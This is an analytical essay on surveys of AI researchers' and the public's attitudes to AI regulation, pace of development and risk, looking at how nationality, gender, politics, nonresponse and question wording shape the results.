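Perhaps researchers educated in China tend to give higher ratings on any scale. As an invented example, suppose US-educated researchers rated Western companies 1.5 and Chinese companies 0.8, while China-educated researchers rated them 1.7 and 1.5. The general tendency could account for a rise of 0.2 in both scores, but the further 0.5 rise for Chinese companies would need another explanation. The same calculation on the real ratings would show how much of the difference is specific to Chinese institutions.

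The result also groups researchers by where they studied, and many with Chinese degrees work abroad. Those who moved from China to the United States might trust the Chinese state less than former classmates who stayed, or might just know more about it than their American colleagues do. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence about researchers who work in China.

The UCL team found no substantial differences between researchers based in the United Kingdom and the rest on any major issue, which helps when comparing the sample with the British public. This does not show that country is unimportant, because British researchers read much of the same news as American ones and often work for the same companies.

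Forecasts have differed far more. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America said 74 years. These are predictions rather than policy views, and they are now old, but the 44-year gap shows how much a sample's mix of countries can affect its overall result.

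### Gender

In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Even if the sample had included just 200 women, the margin of error on that gap would be about 8 points. McClain and colleagues report several other differences:

| View | Male experts | Female experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me personally | 81% | 64% |
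| AI's designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well | 50% | 27% |
| AI's designers take men's views into account at least somewhat well | 73% | 86% |
| I am extremely or very concerned that AI will reduce human connection | 35% | 45% |

Female experts were far more concerned than male experts about bias, the misuse of data and inaccurate information, but the two groups were about equally concerned about job losses and impersonation. Among the general public, most gender differences on these concerns were minimal, so the gap among experts probably comes partly from the work women do in the field or their experience of it.

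Women may more often study fairness or ethics, which would explain part of the difference. Comparing men and women who work on the same topics would help to separate the effects of gender and specialism. Women in AI may also have more often seen designers overlook people like them, which would fit their answers about whose views designers consider.

The UCL results were similar. Bias was the greatest worry of 8% of women and 4% of men, and women agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. GovAI's 2023 survey found no significant gender difference on any of the 50 practices it covered, but with 51 respondents it could have detected only a large one.

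### Belief that AGI is inevitable

The 51% of UCL respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, according to Tech Brew. Yet they were more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5%, against 1% of the rest). Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of them and 10% of the rest.

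Believers in AGI were both keener on rapid development and more worried about extinction, but these views could belong to different people. Only about 5% of believers named existential risk or control, so the group as a whole could have been keener on rapid development even if everyone in that 5% opposed it.

A researcher who expects AGI may think both that it could cure most diseases and that it could destroy humanity. They might still choose speed, for instance because they think somebody will build AGI regardless and want a careful developer to get there first. A researcher who thinks AGI will never exist has no reason to fear that it will kill everyone, and less reason to expect enormous benefits from faster development.

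Researchers who believe AGI is inevitable can also disagree about when it will arrive and whether anyone could control it. Field found that the surveyed experts clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and that the clusters differed on how important safety is. The UCL statement could easily group together researchers from both clusters, even though they disagree about whether AI can be controlled, which is probably the question that matters most for how fast to develop it.

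The correlation in the UCL survey does not show that believing in AGI makes researchers want faster progress, because the influence could run the other way. A researcher who wants rapid progress, perhaps because their career depends on it, might like to believe that AGI is inevitable, since that makes objections seem pointless.

A third factor, such as a researcher's field, could also affect both answers. For example, researchers who work on large language models might be more likely both to think AGI inevitable and to favour the fastest development, perhaps because they see their own systems improve every few months.

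| Specialism | Think AGI inevitable | Of these, want maximum speed | Don't think so | Of these, want maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 350 | 140 (40%) | 150 | 60 (40%) |
| Other topics | 150 | 30 (20%) | 350 | 70 (20%) |
| Total | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

In this example, researchers in the same specialism support fast development equally, whether or not they believe AGI is inevitable. Across the whole sample, support is still 8 points higher among believers because more of them work on language models, where support is higher. Persuading a believer that AGI is not inevitable would not change their view on pace.

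O'Donovan and colleagues warn that their tests establish a difference in proportions, not a cause. Comparing believers and non-believers with the same specialism, employer and country would rule out some alternatives, but not influences the survey didn't measure, such as general optimism about technology. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could show a random half of respondents a good argument that AGI is avoidable, then ask everyone about the pace of development. If the argument reduced both belief in inevitability and support for speed, the belief would probably be part of the cause.

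### Groups that are barely visible

Surveys can miss some groups because of where their organisers recruit. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, points out that the AI Impacts survey left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics. Mitchell was invited anyway but ignored the invitation, and suspects that junior researchers, who get fewer emails, are more likely to answer. Pew did recruit at ethics conferences, but had too few Black or Hispanic experts to report their answers separately. It also had too few experts who were self-employed or worked for nonprofits or the government.

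The lack of data on staff at the leading AI companies is a more serious gap, because they build the systems that most of the governance debate is about. Fewer than a quarter of respondents to the UCL survey worked in industry or government, so it can't show what researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind think.

Anthropic, one of these companies, has since run a much larger survey of its staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of respondents expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and that more than half expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The company surveyed 1,334 staff in August 2026 (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026, a Korean summary of the study), more people than in Pew's entire expert sample.

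But these headline results are forecasts and don't show what staff want. The respondents also all worked for one company, which ran the survey itself, and "staff" includes people who do no research. More than a thousand employees answered, so a leading company could also survey its staff about liability, licensing and the pace of development.

The other large gap in the evidence is researchers working in China. They made up 8% of the UCL respondents who gave a country, or about 300 people. These respondents were probably not typical of researchers in China, because an English questionnaire sent to arXiv authors favours those with international connections. If they were typical, 300 people would be enough to estimate a percentage to within about 6 points. Pew surveyed only US residents, so it excluded researchers working in China.

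Public statements fill the gap only partly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a compilation of remarks in which leaders in both China and the West express concern about AGI, intelligence explosions and loss of control. This is good evidence that such worries extend beyond Western companies, but it can't show how many Chinese researchers share them. Prominent people in any country also choose their public words with their government and employer in mind.

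Other countries are even less well represented. The UCL sample included 714 researchers in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% were in China or India. The other 45 countries averaged about six respondents each.

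## Where researchers and the public agree and disagree, and why

In 2024, AI experts in the United States were about four times as likely as US adults in general to be more excited than concerned about AI. But the two groups were almost equally likely to worry that the government would not regulate it enough. The gap between researchers and the public therefore depends on the topic. It can also depend on how they are compared, since many comparisons use a worldwide survey of researchers and a separate poll of Americans or Britons.

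### Benefits and risks

Pew Research Center asked experts and the public how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned. Experts were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years (56%, against 17% of the public).

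The groups' worries were more alike than their hopes, except on jobs and human relationships. McClain and colleagues report how many people in each group were extremely or very concerned about particular problems:

| Problem | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
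| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

O'Donovan and colleagues found something similar when they compared the UCL survey with a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, a view that fewer than 1% of researchers shared. Yet when respondents picked likely harms from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

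The survey by Bao and colleagues shows the pattern most clearly. It used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar answers, and compared AI scientists with the public. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
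| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The labels suggest that "positive" people see high benefits and low risks, and that "sceptical" people see the opposite. If so, 61.5% of scientists and 25.6% of the public saw high benefits (the ambivalent plus the positive), a gap of 36 points. About half of scientists (50.4%) and 46.5% of the public saw high risks (the ambivalent plus the sceptical), a gap of 4 points. The scientists were more enthusiastic because more of them saw high benefits, even though slightly more of them also saw high risks.

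These answers probably predate ChatGPT, but the Pew and UCL results suggest that the pattern lasted until at least 2024. The pattern also helps explain how experts can be much keener on AI than the public and still worry about lax regulation. A researcher who expects AI to find new drugs and to flood elections with fake videos has reason to be excited and to want rules.

In Pew's survey, 38% of experts and 38% of the public said they were equally concerned and excited about AI. Pew's question doesn't separate people who feel both strongly from people who feel little of either. If Bao and colleagues' profiles are a guide, more of the experts in that 38% had strong mixed feelings, while more of the public were unsure what to think.

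### How much regulation

About six in ten US adults and 56% of experts told Pew that they worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. The two groups may still want different rules. A member of the public who wants every chatbot licensed and an engineer who wants only incident reports could both expect the government to do too little.

The groups were also close on several related questions. Similar shares of the public (55%) and experts (57%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The public was slightly more likely than experts to have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively (62% against 53%) and in companies to develop and use it responsibly (59% against 55%).

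Pew asked the public the confidence questions again in February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in the government had risen to 67% (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), while the share with little or no confidence in companies was still 59% (University of Georgia, *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*). Nobody appears to have asked the experts again, so it is unclear whether their confidence in the government fell too.

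Anthropic (2026), an AI company, commissioned the largest recent US poll, in which YouGov surveyed 51,993 people in November and December 2025. It found that 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the subject and promotes its own proposals for regulation, but the poll also includes results unfavorable to AI companies. Only 15% of respondents trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute also sponsor polls.

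Being "involved" could mean as little as funding research or writing a voluntary code. When the poll listed eight areas, such as national security, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two, privacy and child safety. The 71% is therefore good evidence that most Americans don't want to leave AI entirely to companies, but it doesn't show that they want strict rules in every area.

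### Soldiers, diplomats and scientists

Researchers and the public differed sharply over institutions when the GovAI team compared its 2019 survey of researchers with its 2018 survey of US adults. All scores are on scales from 0 to 3.

| Question | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the US military | 0.73 (US-based only) | 1.56 |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Importance of managing US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 |

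Researchers trusted the UN much more than the military, while the public trusted the military more. The military comparison is the fairest of the three because both groups lived in the United States. Only 56 US-based researchers rated the military, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.83 between their average and the public's. If the researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of their average would be about 0.12, and the gap is almost seven times that.

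The gap in trust in the UN may partly reflect nationality, since the researchers came from many countries and the public only from the US. A researcher in Geneva may trust the UN more than an American researcher does, for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing the US public with only US-based researchers would show how much of the 0.68-point gap remains.

Nationality affects even more how people rate competition between the United States and China. The Americans were rating a rivalry that involved their own country, but many of the researchers were not. The wording of the researchers' question may also have lowered their score. The gap of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that researchers care less than other people about an AI arms race.

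More recent polls suggest that Americans' lack of enthusiasm for the UN does not extend to experts. In Anthropic's poll, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, while 20% trusted international bodies and 20% trusted the federal government. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, in which US adults ranked international organisations first, described those organisations as scientific. Perhaps the public trusts scientists and does not mind whether they work for an international body. If so, its views are closer to researchers' than the UN scores suggest, because researchers rated scientific associations highest.

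### Three specific rules

Researchers and the public can agree that there should be more regulation but disagree about a particular rule. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults the same questions in May 2024. The questions were about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel, for instance pleasure or pain. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know".

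Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, while 41% of researchers agreed and 40% disagreed. Each respondent saw only 7 of 14 statements, so about 290 researchers and 410 members of the public would have rated this one. The 25-point gap in agreement is well outside its margin of error of about 7 points.

The disagreement was mainly about timing. More researchers (78%) than members of the public (70%) rejected the idea that governments should *never* regulate these systems. If the groups of researchers who saw each statement held similar views, at least 37% of researchers (78 − 41) thought that governments should not rule out regulation but did not agree that they should start regulating now.

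Beliefs about danger are a more likely explanation for this disagreement than beliefs about timing. While 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, only 46% of researchers did. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' forecasts of when such AI would exist. The median person in each group gave 2050 as the year by which there would be a 50% chance of it.

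The public was also more open to bans, with 31% in favour of governments banning these systems and 41% against, while 66% of researchers were against. The groups were somewhat closer on safeguards, which 85% of the public and 68% of researchers wanted developers to begin implementing now. Researchers may be warier of governments than of precautions. However, most respondents doubted that any such system existed yet, and they might have answered quite differently about ordinary chatbots.

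Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI), 64% were against and 31% in favour, compared with 90% against and 4% in favour among the public.

In the UCL survey, by contrast, researchers were more likely than the British public to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. O'Donovan and colleagues report figures of 47% for academics, 43% for researchers in industry and 37% for the public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", against 5% of researchers. Without those respondents, the shares are nearly equal, at about 49% for the public (37 / 75) and 47% for researchers (roughly 45 / 95).

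The UCL comparison is probably the better guide to public opinion. Loakman and Lin analysed answers from 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, whom they recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people exchange survey answers. The public sample was unusually hostile to AI, with 77% expecting its long-term impact on society to be negative, compared with 40% of US adults whom Pew asked about the next 20 years. Most of the respondents were European, and Pew's answer options were different, but the 37-point gap suggests that many people took part because they disliked AI.

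The surveys also offered different options. The UCL question included a compromise in which creators could opt out, while Loakman and Lin asked only about use without consent. A person who favours opt-outs could choose the compromise in the first survey but would have to pick a side or stay neutral in the second. The 26-point gap that Loakman and Lin found may still be in the right direction, but it is not a reliable estimate of how far researchers and the public disagree about copyright.

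In the third case, O'Donovan and colleagues asked how important it was for an AI system to explain its decisions, even if this might make the system less accurate. Researchers cared less about explanations than the British public did. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, they want to know why so that they can object or apply again. The researcher who built the software may think more about how many loan decisions it gets right, or may doubt that any simple explanation would be true.

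The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that the two groups also disagreed about who should be responsible for AI's safe use. People who want equally safe products can disagree about whether a regulator or the manufacturer should be in charge, so this finding does not show that either group would accept less safety.

### Pace

The public's views on the pace of AI development look very different from researchers' views. Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were unsure. In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, 35% of researchers wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster progress.

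These surveys were more than two years apart, and AI improved a lot in that time, so some researchers who wanted faster progress in 2023 may have changed their minds. The questions also differed. Researchers were choosing the best speed for the whole world, while Americans were judging the speed they saw around them, and may have been thinking of new models or just of chatbots appearing in their phone apps.

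Differences in the surveys' dates and wording probably don't explain the whole gap between researchers and the public on pace, though the size of the real gap is unknown. Researchers would have matched the public by 2026 only if nearly all of the 38% who wanted faster progress had abandoned that view.

People can also think AI is moving too fast without making a slowdown a priority. When asked in Anthropic's poll what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 27% of respondents put slowing development for safety among their top three choices. Larger shares chose holding companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%).

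### Gender, age and education

The experts Pew surveyed were mostly men, and men were more enthusiastic about AI than women among both experts and the public. Among experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so the overall figure of 47% reflects the sample's mix of men and women. These percentages imply that about a quarter of the experts were women (0.74 × 53 + 0.26 × 30 ≈ 47).

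If men and women had equal weight, the share of experts who were more excited than concerned would fall to 41.5%, the average of 53% for men and 30% for women. The gap with the public would shrink from 36 points to 30.5, so the experts' gender balance explains only 5.5 points of it. The rest is a difference between experts and members of the public of the same gender. McClain and colleagues report that 15% of men and 7% of women in the general public were more excited than concerned, which makes the gap 38 points among men and 23 among women. Female experts were twice as likely as men in the general public to be more excited than concerned.

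Age probably doesn't help explain the gap. Students made up 40% of the experts, so the sample was presumably younger than the adult population, but young Americans are not especially positive about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Young adults' concern has been rising (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*), so the age difference may have been smaller when Pew surveyed the experts in 2024. Even so, there is no sign that a younger sample would be much more enthusiastic.

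Education also does not seem to explain why AI experts worry less than the public about job losses. In Anthropic's poll, people with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more worried about job losses than people who had not studied beyond high school. AI experts are among the most educated people in the country, yet they were less than half as likely as the public to be highly concerned.

### Politics

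If AI experts lean towards one party, their answers might reflect their politics more than their work. Pew broke down its results by party only for the public, but those figures still allow a rough test of this.

| View in 2024 | Democrats | Republicans | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry more about too little regulation | 64% | 55% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 54% | 70% | 53% |
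| Little or no confidence in companies to be responsible with AI | 59% | 60% | 55% |

US academics are mostly Democrats, which might explain why experts had more confidence than the public in the government's ability to regulate AI. The experts' figure, 53%, was almost identical to the Democrats'. But experts resembled Republicans in how often they feared too little regulation, so a Democratic lean can't explain both results. The parties also barely differed in their views of companies, so political leaning can't explain much there.

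Politics may matter more for trust in the military and the UN. Republicans have long had more confidence than Democrats in the armed forces and less in the UN, so a mostly Democratic group of researchers would differ from the public in the direction the GovAI survey found. Comparing researchers with members of the public who support the same party would show how much of the gap is due to party differences.

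### Knowledge and familiarity

Researchers often suspect that people fear AI because they don't understand it. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against this explanation, which social scientists have found inadequate for other technologies. The survey evidence mostly supports their caution, although it doesn't rule out that knowledge plays some role.

The public seems more likely to underestimate what AI can do than to exaggerate it. McClain and colleagues found that 51% of experts, but only 19% of the public, thought AI would drive people around better than professional drivers do. Pew also found that 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Greater knowledge can make a person more pessimistic about a particular job, even though experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs (39% against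 64%).

Anthropic's study of its own staff and the public shows a similar difference in expectations. Sacher and colleagues found that in August 2026, 39% of US adults thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while more than half of staff did.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the Korean summary of the study, reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. People who have seen AI save that much time may find it easier to imagine large benefits, which is the kind of belief on which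 researchers and the public differ most.

Wider use of AI does not seem to have made the public more enthusiastic about it, however. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Over roughly the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited went from 51% to the 52% reported in TechSpot's *Pew survey*. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an index based on more than 7,300 US adults, in which public sentiment stood at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100 by October 2026, on the negative side of the midpoint.

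General technical knowledge doesn't seem to close the gap either. About 30% of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey worked in technology but not in AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from the others'. That group had only about 64 people, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that informing the public better, as Loakman and Lin recommend, would bring the two sides together.

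The heaviest users of AI are the members of the public whose views most resemble those of researchers. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home in late 2025, according to a poll by Anthropic. They were less worried than the public about every harm the poll listed and much less likely to want development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. AI researchers are similarly enthusiastic about AI and less inclined than the public to want a slowdown, but they support regulation about as much as the public does.

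These heavy users are disproportionately young, male and educated, and nearly two thirds call themselves early adopters of technology. Anthropic suspects that their outlook, more than their use of AI, explains why they worry less. If that is right, persuading reluctant people to use a chatbot every day would not make them enthusiastic about AI.

### Money and personal benefit

Loakman and Lin suggest that researchers have a conflict of interest over copyright because they earn their living from AI. Practitioners can build products and advance their careers faster if they don't have to ask permission, while many other people see AI as a threat to their jobs.

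Financial interest may explain researchers' enthusiasm for AI, but it doesn't explain their views on regulation well. If researchers were mainly protecting their incomes, most should fear that the government will go too far, but 56% of the experts Pew surveyed feared that it would not go far enough. Industry researchers' support for explicit permission in the UCL survey is also evidence against a financial explanation. However, some researchers may think that modest regulation would help their industry by making customers trust it.

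Personal benefit is broader than money. It includes interesting work, time saved on dull tasks and better medical care. In Pew's surveys, the groups that most often expected AI to benefit them were also the most excited about it:

| Group | Expect AI to benefit them personally | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the general public | 18% | 7% |
| Men in the general public | 31% | 15% |
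| Female experts | 64% | 30% |
| Male experts | 81% | 53% |

Among the public as a whole, 24% expected to benefit and 11% were excited. Among experts, 76% expected to benefit. If excitement rose in proportion to expected benefit, about 35% of experts would be excited (76 × 11 / 24). That would account for 24 points of the 36-point gap in excitement between experts and the public, far more than gender does. The two contributions can't be added, because men are more likely than women to expect a benefit.

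The 24 points are a generous estimate, because liking AI could lead people to expect good things from it, rather than the reverse. Among the public, 33% were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. Some of those unsure members of the public may become more positive if AI cures a relative's illness, or more hostile if they lose their job to it.

Career choice could produce the same pattern even if pay and knowledge had no influence. People who find AI exciting are more likely to study it, and those who come to dislike it can leave. One-time surveys can't distinguish this from the effects of working in the field. Researchers could do so by surveying computer science students before they choose a specialism and again five years later. If the future AI researchers were already much more enthusiastic than their classmates in the first survey, most of the gap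 would have existed before they started working on AI.

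## How wording, nonresponse and the age of the data affect the results

A survey's margin of error usually covers only the chance differences between a random sample and the whole group. It doesn't account for people who didn't respond, questions that respondents understood differently, or opinions that have changed since the survey. Any of these can shift a result about governance by more than the published margin.

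### People who did not answer

In the GovAI survey, 59% of respondents supported pre-publication review. If all 524 respondents had answered that question, the margin of error would be about 4 points, which would leave a clear majority. But the team contacted 3,030 people, and 2,506 did not respond. If 48% of those people supported review, support among everyone contacted would be just under 50%.

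Zhang and colleagues report answers to this question from only 373 people. That widens the margin of error to 5 points but barely changes the calculation.

The same method works for other results:

| Result | Share of respondents | Share of nonrespondents that would bring the total to 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support pre-publication review (GovAI) | 59% | 48% | 11 points |
| Hold creators responsible for AI's impacts (UCL) | About 67% | 49% | 18 points |
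| Want more priority for safety research (AI Impacts) | 70% | 47% | 23 points |
| Oppose work on autonomous weapons (GovAI) | 74% | 45% | 29 points |

People who answer a survey could plausibly differ by 11 points from people who don't, but a difference of 29 points is much less likely. Nonresponse is therefore much less likely to explain the majority against autonomous weapons than the majority for review.

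To check whether respondents differed from nonrespondents, Zhang and colleagues collected public information on a random sample of 446 nonrespondents. Respondents had a lower average h-index (14 against 20), which measures how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work. They were also more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%). The two groups were similar in gender and region, and the team saw no evidence of worrying bias.

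The difference in where respondents and nonrespondents work is too small to overturn the majority in favor of review. The share of academics was 12 percentage points lower among nonrespondents. Even if academics were 30 points more supportive of review than everyone else, this would make support only 3.6 points lower among nonrespondents (0.12 × 30).

Comparing h-indexes can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar careers. Two professors in the same department may have the same h-index, but the one who cares about publication ethics may answer the survey while the other ignores it. Suppose a third of the people contacted were keen on AI governance, and that 70% of them supported review, compared with 40% of the rest. True support would be 50%, but the survey would find 59% if the keen third were about three and a half times as likely to answer (33% against 9.5%). That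 is a large difference in response rates, especially for a survey that also asked about forecasts and immigration, but comparing h-indexes would not reveal it.

The AI Impacts team tried to prevent this by describing the survey's topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies to critics in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left because they objected to the content. Grace also reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was 5% both in the whole sample and among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the 5% figure does not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence about attitudes to governance, because Grace did not repeat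 the test on those questions.

Some people may avoid a survey because they dislike how campaigners will use the results. In 2024 Grace's team invited people who had declined its survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as advocacy for slowing AI. Grace mentions 10% as a possible share of nonrespondents who declined for this reason, but doubts it is that high.

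If it were, the effect on the pace question could be substantial. Suppose 10% of nonrespondents in 2023 didn't respond for this reason and all wanted faster progress, while everyone else had the same views as the respondents. Support for faster progress would then be about 44% instead of 38%, and support for slower progress about 32% instead of 35%, turning a near tie into a 12-point lead. This is close to a worst case, but the published margin of error does not account for it.

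Grace and colleagues also found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Their underrepresentation matters most for questions on which they disagree with academics, such as how much to trust companies.

### The wording of questions

The 59% who supported pre-publication review were endorsing a more demanding process than the paper's short definition suggests. The full GovAI questionnaire described it as a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could lead to decisions such as leaving parts of the work unpublished. Respondents were also told to consider the resources this would take, such as researchers' time.

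The format of the question about review may have raised support. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which researchers call acquiescence. If 10 in every 100 respondents would also have agreed that institutions should *not* practise review, only 49 of the 59 supporters actually favoured it. A survey can measure this effect by giving a random half of its respondents the opposite statement. The AI Impacts question on pace mostly avoided the problem because respondents chose a speed instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

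The lack of a middle option probably mattered more. If half of those who agreed or disagreed "somewhat" had chosen a neutral answer instead, about 40% would have supported review and 24% opposed it. Supporters would still outnumber opponents, but they would no longer be a majority.

"Don't know" answers affect percentages and averages differently. On the question about pre-publication review, 24 of the 373 respondents chose "I don't know". Support is 59% in the published results, which include them in the total, and 64% (223 of 349) if they are left out.

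When Zhang and colleagues calculated averages, they gave each "don't know" the average score of the other respondents. The people with an opinion on review averaged about 0.34 on a scale from -2 to 2, so each undecided person also received 0.34. This leaves the average unchanged but makes the results look more precise than they are, because it treats undecided people as if they held a typical opinion. Here it shrinks the standard error by about 6%, and it would have shrunk it by a quarter if a quarter of respondents had been undecided.

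Undefined terms can have much larger effects. O'Donovan and colleagues left "AGI" and "open source" undefined, and they warn that the answers depend on how each respondent understood the terms. The AI Impacts forecasts suggest how much a definition can matter. The forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 was for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 69 years later, in 2116, even though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. A researcher's view on whether AGI is inevitable, or whether to pause work on it, could easily depend on which achievement they have in mind.

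Wording matters less for some questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents to the question on safety research an extra example of such research, about bias, and it made no difference to the results. The GovAI survey defined AI safety more broadly than Grace's 2016 survey, and Zhang and colleagues warned that this might explain part of the rise in support since 2016. But Grace's team returned to the 2016 definition in 2022 and found the same level of support as GovAI, 68%, so the broader definition does not seem to explain the rise.

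Reports can also mislead by omitting the question that was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) presents this as experts giving the rapid scenario only a 23% chance, which is a different claim. Even if every expert were 60% sure of that scenario, they might disagree widely about how many panellists would choose it. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its own report after critics pointed out the error.

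### The dispute between the UCL and AI Impacts teams

O'Donovan and colleagues list the AI Impacts survey among those that received wide coverage despite poor design or small samples. The survey had 2,778 respondents, so their complaint is about its design. They object that it treats researchers as forecasters and hides the diversity of their views, that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently.

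Grace replies with two reasons to collect forecasts even if they are unreliable. First, people had often claimed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the answers disproved this. Second, governments have to guess about the future, because deciding whether to hurry or regulate a technology depends on a guess about its benefits and harms. Grace prefers the guesses of many well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

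Grace also criticises the UCL survey for its response rate of about 4% and for not reporting any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. Both points are fair, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents partly selected themselves. Grace's complaint that the team discarded 20% of completed surveys is weaker, since the team kept only responses from people who had ticked the consent box. The complaint that it was unclear how the team chose its sample is also weaker now that the 2026 paper explains the method.

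The AI Impacts team has the stronger case on nonresponse, but O'Donovan and colleagues are partly right about framing. A respondent who thinks extinction is a distraction can enter 0% but cannot say what they would rather discuss. The UCL question about people's greatest worry let respondents do that. But half of the AI Impacts respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction, so the survey was broader than its critics suggest.

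### Answers from before the agents

The main surveys took place between September 2019 and October 2024, before today's AI agents, which can work on long tasks by themselves, and before AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the least optimistic quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2025 gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI's mathematical results in 2026 came much sooner than either forecast implied.

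Attitudes that depended on such expectations may have changed. Someone who wanted faster progress in 2023 because powerful AI seemed decades away has lost that reason. Someone who thought all advanced models should be open source may have pictured a model that wrote poor essays rather than one that could break into a company's network. Opposition to a halt in AGI research could have weakened among people who thought current methods would never lead to AGI.

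Other attitudes depend more on values. A researcher who thinks that companies should ask before using an artist's work has no obvious reason to change their mind because AI can now prove theorems. The same goes for someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they think a person should take responsibility for every killing. But someone who gave the same survey answer only because the weapon might mistake a farmer for a soldier could change their mind if it became more accurate.

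The AI Impacts surveys allow a rough test of how closely one attitude follows forecasts:

| Survey year | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 49% |
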